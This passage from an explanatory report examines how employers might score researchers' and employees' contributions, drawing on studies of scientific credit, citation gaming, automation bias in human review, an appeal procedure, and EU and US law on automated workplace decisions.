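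The researchers also tried to work out what the co-authors had lost. If the stars had helped mainly through their connections, the loss should have been greater where the star had ties to the committees that award federal grants, linked many other scientists, or had trained the co-author. The researchers found no clear sign of any of these effects, and working at the same institution made no difference either. Co-authors whose research topics were closest to the star's lost the most, about 12%, and the loss was greater when other scientists had cited the star heavily. This pattern suggests that the co-authors lost a source of ideas. The researchers could not rule out other kinds of influence, such as a star's standing with journal editors, and they note that other groups may have grown to fill the gap.

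Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, separated helpful scientists from productive ones. He used software to extract names from the acknowledgements in 50,541 articles in The Journal of Immunology, where authors thank people who aren't co-authors. He called an immunologist helpful if she had ever been in the top fifth for acknowledgements in a year, and productive if she had ever been in the top 5% for both citations and papers weighted by journal. He then studied what happened to the co-authors of 149 immunologists who died:

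| Type of scientist | Number who died | Average number of papers | Change in co-authors' quality-weighted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive and helpful | 35 | 83 | −16% |
| Helpful only | 28 | 28 | −14% |
| Productive only | 17 | 59 | No clear change |
| Neither | 69 | 23 | (baseline) |

The last column compares each group's co-authors with those of the scientists in the bottom row. A publication count would rate the scientists who were only productive about twice as high as those who were only helpful. Yet losing a scientist who was only productive did co-authors no more harm than losing an ordinary one, while losing a helpful one made their work worse. They still published as many papers as the baseline group, but in less prominent journals and with fewer citations. Counting papers would therefore have missed both the helpful scientists' contribution and the harm of losing them.

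The kind of help mattered too. Oettl sorted the acknowledgements by keywords and found the largest and clearest loss, about 15%, after the death of people whom authors had thanked for suggestions, discussion or criticism. The loss was about 4% for people thanked for technical assistance, which could easily be chance. Technical work usually leaves better records than conversation, so trace-based scoring would tend to favour the kind of help whose loss mattered less. In the leaf project, Lena's suggestion and Omar's criticism are the kinds of help that co-authors missed most.

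Acknowledgements partly measure status, because some authors thank a famous professor out of politeness. Only 17 of the dead scientists were productive without being helpful, a small group from which to conclude that their deaths did not harm colleagues' work. Both studies also concern elite or established academics, and a company's research team may share ideas differently. Still, in 1995 the correlation between immunologists' acknowledgements and their citations was only 0.17, so an employer can learn very little from a scientist's citations about how much she helps others.

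### Who codes and who becomes an author

An employer could combine several kinds of record, but in science they often disagree. Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025), in *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, linked 138,596 research articles to the GitHub projects containing their code, and trained a model to match authors to GitHub accounts. The 19,900 articles they examined closely had an average of 4.8 authors, only one of whom, on average, had committed any code. A commit count would therefore give no credit to nearly four in five of the people listed as authors.

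About 70% of first authors had committed code, compared with 10% of middle authors and 8% of last authors, who in many fields lead the laboratory. Scoring a whole laboratory by commit count would mainly rank people by career stage.

Some people also write code for a study without becoming authors. In 28.6% of the articles, at least one person who had committed code to the project matched none of the authors. That figure overstates how often credit is missing. When the researchers checked 200 of these people by hand, 39% weren't authors, about 30% were authors whom the model had failed to match, and the rest had too little public information to tell. If each of these articles had one unmatched contributor, between 11% and 20% of all articles would have a code contributor who wasn't an author. The true share could be higher, since some articles had several unmatched contributors.

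Leaving these people off the author list was not always unfair. Even the more active confirmed non-authors had typically made only about a tenth of the commits, and many teams would acknowledge that much work without offering authorship. But the unclear cases included people who had done much more, including project owners. Commits can at least draw attention to them.

Brown and colleagues also compared coding with the h-index, a common measure of a scientist's standing. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each. Among researchers with the same number of publications, those who coded for every paper had an h-index about 62% lower than those who never coded. Much of this gap probably reflects career stage, since junior scientists do most of the coding. Among people who were usually first authors, the gap was 22%, and those who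 coded only occasionally had a higher h-index than non-coders. Still, in both comparisons, ranking researchers by commit count would put different people at the top than ranking them by citations.

Author lists are not a neutral record of contribution either. *Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) used university payroll records to identify who had worked on each research grant, including people never named on a paper. The records covered 128,859 people in 9,778 teams. Women made up 48% of the people and 35% of the authors.

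Part of that difference arises because women more often held research staff jobs, which rarely lead to authorship. The researchers then compared people within the same team, allowing for job title and days worked. Women were still 13% less likely than men to be named as authors on any given article from their team and 58% less likely to be named as inventors on a patent. The gap was wider for articles with more citations.

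Payroll records show who was paid and for how long but not what each person did, so some of the gap could come from differences in the work. The researchers therefore also surveyed 2,660 scientists. About 43% of women and 38% of men said colleagues had left them off a paper they had contributed to, and 49% of women and 39% of men said others had underestimated their contribution. Respondents may overrate their own work, although it isn't obvious why women would do so more than men.

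Author lists are a convenient but flawed standard for testing or training an AI system that scores researchers. A system that matched them perfectly would leave out the helpers Oettl identified from acknowledgements and credit women less than men for work on the same team.

### How scoring changes the research

An employer that scores researchers should also expect their research to change. Italy is the best-documented case. After a 2010 reform, scientists there needed a national qualification to get a university post or a promotion. In the natural sciences and engineering, candidates had to pass thresholds on at least two of three measures (articles, citations and the h-index). At first, each threshold was the median for people who already held the rank the candidate was seeking. A committee made the final decision, but generally only about candidates who had passed.

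The system counted citations that scientists gave to their own papers. A researcher whose ten papers have nine citations each has an h-index of 9. If she writes one more paper and cites all ten, her h-index rises to 10. Colleagues can also agree to cite one another, which is harder to detect because nobody's self-citations look unusual.

Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for both tricks at once by treating the country as the author. They calculated the percentage of all citations to a country's papers that came from papers by authors in the same country:

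I = 100 × S / C,

where S is the number of citations from within the country and C is the total. Some of these citations are normal, so the researchers looked for unusual changes. They compared Italy with other large scientific countries, such as France, Germany and the United States, from 2000 to 2016. Italy's figure began to climb away from the others after the new rules arrived, and the country ended up with the highest share of all. International collaboration raises the measure automatically, because a joint paper counts as domestic for every country involved, but Italy had the lowest rate of collaboration in the group.

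A follow-up, *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (Baccini and Petrovich, 2023), examined 50 countries. The domestic share fell over time in most of them. Twelve, including Italy, Indonesia, Russia and Saudi Arabia, had unusual trends, and all twelve had adopted policies that rewarded citations directly or indirectly. Timing alone can't prove that the policies were responsible, and the method can't distinguish a strategic citation from an honest one. But Baccini and colleagues cite a separate study of four Italian research areas, which found that self-citation rose among the scientists who still needed to reach the thresholds. This makes the policy explanation more convincing.

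Self-citation wastes little time. Scoring could do more damage by steering researchers away from projects that will probably fail, as Priya's did. Suppose a safe project yields one useful result every year, while a risky one has a 10% chance each year of a breakthrough worth 15 ordinary results and otherwise yields nothing. The risky project is worth 1.5 results a year on average. But a researcher who chooses it will look worse than a colleague on the safe project in nine years out of ten, and has a 59% chance of producing nothing in five years. A company with 20 such researchers would do better on average if all of them took the risk, but hardly any would if it dismissed people with low annual scores.

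Funding that tolerates early failure may avoid this problem. In a 2011 study, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The institute gave its scientists freedom to experiment and judged them over a long period, while the government grants had shorter cycles and stricter renewals. The institute's scientists produced influential papers at a much higher rate and explored more new topics. However, the institute picks outstanding people, so some of the difference may come from who they were, despite the researchers' efforts to match the two groups.

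This gives employers a reason to score research over years instead of months, or to score how well somebody chose and ran an experiment instead of how it turned out. An LLM rater could help with the second. Given Priya's plan and log, it could judge whether each of her 30 runs tested something new, or whether the first ten had already answered the question. A person could do this too, but few managers would read the logs of 30 runs. Researchers might then write plans to please the rater, though, and good planning is only one part of good research. The employer therefore faces the usual choice in the multitask model between rewarding an imperfect measure and leaving researchers on a salary.

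### Records that could show more

All of this evidence counts against simple scores, but some of it shows that better records can identify people whom the usual ones miss. Oettl used software to find helpful scientists in text that authors had written for another purpose. Brown and colleagues found coders who were missing from author lists, and Ross and colleagues found whole groups of people in payroll files. A system that used several such sources could give fairer credit than a manager who knows only who presented the results.

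Contribution statements are the simplest addition. Many journals now ask authors to say who did what, often using CRediT, a standard list of roles. In the leaf project, Priya's role would be "investigation", Jonas's "software" and Omar's "validation". Lena's would be "conceptualization" if the others made her an author. These statements record ideas and criticism that commits miss. They are less useful for ranking, because someone who wrote two lines and someone who wrote the whole program can both have the role "software". Teams also write their own statements, and the people Ross and colleagues interviewed said senior researchers often decide who gets credit, by unwritten rules. Commit records can be used to check the statements, at least for code.

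A company could also ask its researchers to name the people outside the project who helped them. Jonas would probably name Lena, especially if he lost nothing by it. Oettl's measure worked in a field where authors gained little by thanking one person rather than another. If mentions were worth money, colleagues could trade them as easily as citations. The list is therefore most useful for finding people like Lena.

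If the company transcribed every meeting, an LLM rater might also trace an idea back to the first person who mentioned it in one, but it would still miss conversations held elsewhere, such as on a train.

If researchers work in changing combinations, an employer can also estimate each person's effect without new records, by comparing how the different teams do. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones did this for scientists and inventors in 2019. Suppose that papers by Priya and Omar average 20 citations, papers by Priya and Jonas 12, and papers by Omar and Jonas 16. If each person adds a fixed number of citations to any paper, the only values that fit are 8 for Priya, 12 for Omar and 4 for Jonas.

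The scores depend on how the employer assumes people's contributions combine. If their effects multiply instead of adding up, the best-fitting scores are about 3.9, 5.2 and 3.1. Omar still comes first, but his score is 1.7 times Jonas's instead of three times. The method only works if people change partners. If the same four always work together, the employer has only one result from which to estimate four scores. The method also leaves out helpers who aren't on the list, so if Lena gives someone an idea on the train, that person gets the credit for it.

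The method's main advantage is that it relies on results rather than activity. With a large database of papers and patents, the estimates can average out a lot of luck. A company with 30 researchers and a dozen projects a year has far less data, and its projects may be too different to compare.

A research organisation could run the missing direct test on projects it has already finished. It could ask everybody on a project to divide 100 points of credit privately among their colleagues, excluding themselves, and to name any outsiders who helped. An AI model would divide the same points using only the records. Large disagreements would show which kinds of work the model undervalues, and the list of outsiders would show whom it never considered. The colleagues' answers would also be biased, as the findings on women's credit suggest, so the organisation should look at later results too. When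 somebody moves to another department, it can check whether their former colleagues do worse, much as the studies of dead scientists did. People who move aren't a random sample, but there are many more of them than scientists who die.

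## Human review, appeal and the law

Employers that use scores often say that a manager makes the final decision, as Meta did when its laid-off employees sued. A manager's review protects employees only if the manager can find and correct the score's mistakes, which can be common. If a score correlates with contribution at 0.8, about 44 of every 100 people scored in the bottom tenth don't belong there.

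### What a reviewer needs

Boran points out in *When does human approval become merely decorative?* that a manager can approve a ranking without reading it and still have formally made a decision. Checking the ranking properly takes time. Suppose a manager has 40 hours to check 100 flagged programmers, or 24 minutes each. If a programmer merged 30 changes in the quarter and each takes 20 minutes to read, reading them all takes ten hours. In 24 minutes the manager can read the score, the model's explanation and perhaps one change.

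She also needs the work itself, because the explanation alone lets her judge whether the score sounds plausible, but not whether it is right. For work that leaves no record, she needs to talk to colleagues.

The reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the score without facing consequences for it. If a department must cut ten jobs, a reviewer who takes one employee off the list has to name another, which is a strong reason to leave the first one on it.

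The employer should record how often reviewers overrule the score and how those cases turn out. A reviewer who approves all 100 flags has probably not looked closely, but one who overrules the right number may still have picked the wrong cases. A better test is to alter the scores on some old cases, mix them into her pile and count how many she catches. Because the cases are old, the test puts nobody's job at risk.

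### How far people defer to a score

People can follow a wrong score even when the evidence against it is in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans. Each scan came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

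In a similar test on hiring, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) had 528 people choose job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured applicants of one race. Participants who saw neutral recommendations, or none, chose white and non-white applicants about equally often. Those who saw severely biased recommendations followed them about 90% of the time. Real managers might take more care, because they would be choosing their own future colleagues.

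Staff at a child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. A technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. Staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

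Overruling a score does not always improve a decision. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. New employees stayed about 15% longer once the test was in use, but managers who often overruled its recommendations hired people who left sooner. That test predicted how long people would stay, but few employers have shown that their contribution scores predict anything.

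A reviewer adds most when she knows something the score misses. Suppose the company combines the score with a manager's independent rating of everyone, and that rating correlates with contribution at 0.5, about what Scullen and colleagues' figures imply for a single rater. If the two make unrelated errors, the best combination correlates with contribution at 0.82, compared with 0.80 for the score alone, and about 59 of 100 flags are right instead of 56. If the manager has studied the work closely enough for her rating to correlate at 0.8, the combination reaches 0.88 and about 66 flags are right. Most of that gain disappears if she looks at the score first, because she then tends to repeat its errors.

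Asking reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see the score should make them less likely to accept a wrong one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, using a task about choosing healthier meals. People followed wrong advice less often than when the advice merely came with an explanation, but they liked these designs less. None of these studies involved managers reviewing a colleague's contribution score.

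### An appeal, step by step

Suppose a company's score puts Ben in the bottom tenth and the company proposes to dismiss him. A workable appeal would go like this:

1. The company tells Ben in writing, before it decides anything, what it proposes, what his score is, and which records and dates the score covers. It puts the dismissal on hold while he appeals.

2. Ben gets the items behind the score, including those that the noise filter threw out, along with the weights or the rubric and the model's reasons. The company removes private details about his colleagues. A list of counted items is more useful to him than the formula, because he can see what is missing from it.

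3. Ben corrects the record. He may find that 40 of his commits sit under an old email address, or that the score treated three weeks of sick leave as idle. He can also add work that left no trace and name colleagues who can confirm it. The company recalculates the score and shows him both versions.

4. Somebody who has not seen either score judges the work afresh. This person should not report to the manager who proposed the dismissal.

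5. The company gives Ben a written decision with reasons by a fixed date. If it finds an error that could affect others, such as the one with email addresses, it corrects everybody's score and not only his.

Hiding the score in the fourth step is difficult, because a reviewer who receives only files from people appealing low scores knows roughly what each score was. The company can mix in files from a few colleagues in the same role who scored in the middle, without telling her which are which. She then has to say whose work is weakest, and the company learns whether her judgment matches the scores.

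If the fresh judgement takes ten hours at €60 an hour, it costs €600. If a mistaken dismissal costs €30,000, as the earlier example assumed, fresh judgements pay for themselves by preventing one such dismissal in every 50 appeals. Appeals alone will still miss many errors, because employees who are new, shy or already looking for another job may not appeal.

### The French fine

The most useful European case for employers is the €40,000 fine that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, imposed on a property company on 19 December 2024 for monitoring its staff too closely. The company had installed ordinary software, which Privacy Laws & Business' *France* identifies as Time Doctor, on the computers of people who worked from home. The CNIL didn't name the company because it was small, but it publicised the case to inform other employees who might face the same monitoring.

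The software recorded "inactivity" whenever an employee didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes, according to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). It also took regular screenshots and timed people's use of websites that the company had already classed as productive or non-productive, according to Hogan Lovells. In the office, two cameras continuously captured video and sound, including in a break area.

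The CNIL objected that time away from the keyboard can be real work, such as a meeting or a phone call. Keyboard activity was therefore an invalid measure of work in the same way as a commit count, yet the company could deduct unexplained inactive time from wages.

Enforcement Tracker lists breaches of six articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The breaches cover collecting more data than necessary, having no lawful basis, failing to inform people properly, poor security, and not assessing the risks beforehand. HR Policy Global's *GDPR* reports the company's defence that the measures had lasted only 11 weeks and that it had told staff about the software orally. Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* reports that the CNIL found the software ran from September 2021 to October 2022.

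An employer that scores commits and tickets collects far less data than the French company did, but one that has a language model read every chat message comes closer. For either employer, it takes little effort to complete the written notice and risk assessment that the French company skipped before the system starts.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal clearly has such an effect. An employer can rely on an exception if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the employee explicitly consents. However, an employee who fears for her job can hardly consent freely. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still demand that a human be involved, give her side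 and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but courts and regulators don't accept a human signature alone as enough to avoid it. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case about drivers whose accounts the company had closed over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

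The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, extended Article 22 on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A vendor that sells employee scores could therefore also be making automated decisions when its customers routinely act on them. It is less clear whether the ruling covers scores that an employer calculates itself, because SCHUFA concerned two separate companies.

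The Court's ruling of 27 February 2025 on Dun & Bradstreet Austria bears on the second step of an appeal. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the procedure had used their data, and that providing a complex formula was not enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough. Ben's employer could tell him, for example, that four more code reviews would have taken him out of the bottom tenth. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show it to the court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

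In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify, so employers should check the current text.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts stricter rules on systems it classifies as high-risk, including those intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers (artificialintelligenceact.eu). These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. The standards bodies had published one of these standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

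The high-risk rules don't apply to a system that a private employer starts using before December 2027, unless the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make older systems comply by August 2030. Employers therefore have a reason to install scoring systems early. A private employer's LLM rater may soon lose its exemption if the supplier keeps replacing the model, but it is uncertain which updates would count as significant changes.

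The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) explains that a system that systematically evaluates workers is likely to be high-risk even if it doesn't directly affect pay or hours. The Act exempts minor tools unless they profile people. Profiling includes automatically assessing someone's work performance, so almost no contribution score can qualify for the exemption.

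The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a law firm that combines lawyers' billing hours, turnaround times and replies to email into a score and uses it to hand out work, which makes the system high-risk. A ride-hailing platform's system is also high-risk if it sets pay by algorithm and has formal human oversight but appeals rarely change anything. A tool that polishes a promotion report after the manager has finished judging is exempt. Asking a chatbot to word a review is therefore probably exempt too, but a manager who pastes in six months of messages and asks for a rating is probably using it in a high-risk way.

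The Act covers only AI, and a weighted sum whose rules people wrote themselves probably isn't AI under its definition. Xsolla's 30 measures might therefore fall outside the Act, but the GDPR would still apply.

The European Commission's *Article 26* will require employers to assign oversight of an AI scoring system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Employers will also have to tell workers and their representatives before they start using the system. The article doesn't mention giving the people who oversee it time or access to the underlying work, although "support" could include both.

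Employees will also be able to ask what part the system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the article's text. This right will probably have little practical effect until the high-risk classification applies, and AlgoSoc argues that it adds only a little to the right in the GDPR.

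Countries may protect workers more strongly than the Act does. In Germany, for example, works councils (elected bodies that represent staff) already have a say over technical systems that monitor performance.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons (European Commission, *AI Act*). The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, so a company may not use AI to rate support agents on how cheerful they sound. Sentiment tools that analyze only the wording of messages fall outside the ban, but they can still be high-risk if the employer uses them to evaluate people.

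### The United States

The United States has no federal law on scoring employees. Ordinary discrimination and leave laws apply, and some states have added their own rules.

California has two sets of rules. The first, from its Civil Rights Council, took effect on 1 October 2025. It applies the state's discrimination law to automated systems that make employment decisions or help people make them, and requires employers to keep the related data for four years. Whether an employer tested its system for bias can count for or against it in a lawsuit.

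The second set comes from the state's privacy agency and covers larger businesses. From 1 January 2027 they must give notice before using automated technology for significant decisions such as pay, promotion and dismissal, and must explain its use on request. In many cases employees can opt out, unless the business lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. To avoid them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This test is more concrete than the EU's wording, but an employer could easily claim to meet it, and the agency would need records of actual reviews to disprove the claim.

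California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. He objected that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools, and pointed to the state privacy agency's rules.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if the effect is unintended. Employers must also tell staff when they use AI for decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal, but the law gives no right to appeal.

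Colorado passed the most far-reaching law in 2024. It required employers to assess the impact of high-risk systems, let people correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where feasible. The legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 and was still working on a narrower replacement that year. Employers with staff in Colorado will need to check which version applies and from when.

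### Ways to limit the harm

Employers can avoid much of this trouble by not ranking individuals. They could score only teams, show each score only to the employee it describes, use a score only to prompt a closer look, or examine the work of a few randomly chosen people in depth. Nobody seems to have compared these options for AI contribution scores, but there is evidence on similar practices.

The evidence on team scores comes from research on pay. In *Team Incentives and Performance* (2017), Friebel, Heinz and colleagues randomly chose some of a German bakery chain's 193 shops to receive a team bonus for reaching a sales target. Sales in those shops rose by about 3%, and the extra profit was larger than the cost of the bonus. Shop teams are small and share one clear result, while a 60-person department has neither advantage and each member gains little from extra effort. In a team of two,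 however, a team score nearly identifies the individual.

Feedback is the best-tested option, and the results are mixed. Kluger and DeNisi (1996) combined 607 estimates of its effect and found that it improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average but made it worse in more than a third of cases. Telling people their rank can lower their performance. In a field experiment with furniture salespeople, Barankay (2012) found that those who stopped receiving their rank sold 11% more. An employer would do better to show people their own work and how to improve it. Private feedback may also stay outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission's example of such feedback is a training tool that reports only to the employee, so it would be much harder to argue that a "feedback" score managers can open is exempt.

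A score that only prompts a review can be less accurate than one that decides the outcome. In a company of 1,000 people with a score that correlates at 0.8 with actual contribution, the bottom tenth of scores contains about 56 of the 100 lowest contributors, and the bottom fifth contains about 79. Reviewers of the bottom fifth would have to examine 200 people and clear the roughly 121 who aren't among the lowest 100. Allegheny County uses its score in much the same way, to help decide whether to open an investigation but not how it ends, and its staff caught some of the faulty scores. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment would probably have cleared too few people. Using scores this way therefore depends on reviewers who judge the work before they see the score, and it would still be high-risk under the AI Act.

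Random in-depth review needs no score. If a company of 1,000 reviews 100 people a year for ten hours each, the reviews take 1,000 hours, roughly half of one full-time job. Reviewers might examine any piece of work, including help to colleagues, so employees gain little by concentrating on what a formula counts. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) tested random checks at a call-centre company whose staff could claim donations that nobody had pledged. When staff saw the company catch fewer of their false claims, they made more on average, although many people didn't cheat more. This is evidence that checks deter simple dishonesty, but not that they measure contribution well.

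Random review is a poor basis for pay, because each employee would be reviewed only about once in ten years. It works better as a check on a score that the employer already uses. Among the 800 people whom the closer-look system does not select, about 21 belong in the bottom tenth, so a random sample of 50 would contain one or two of them. If reviewers find ten, the score is missing far more of these people than the company thought.
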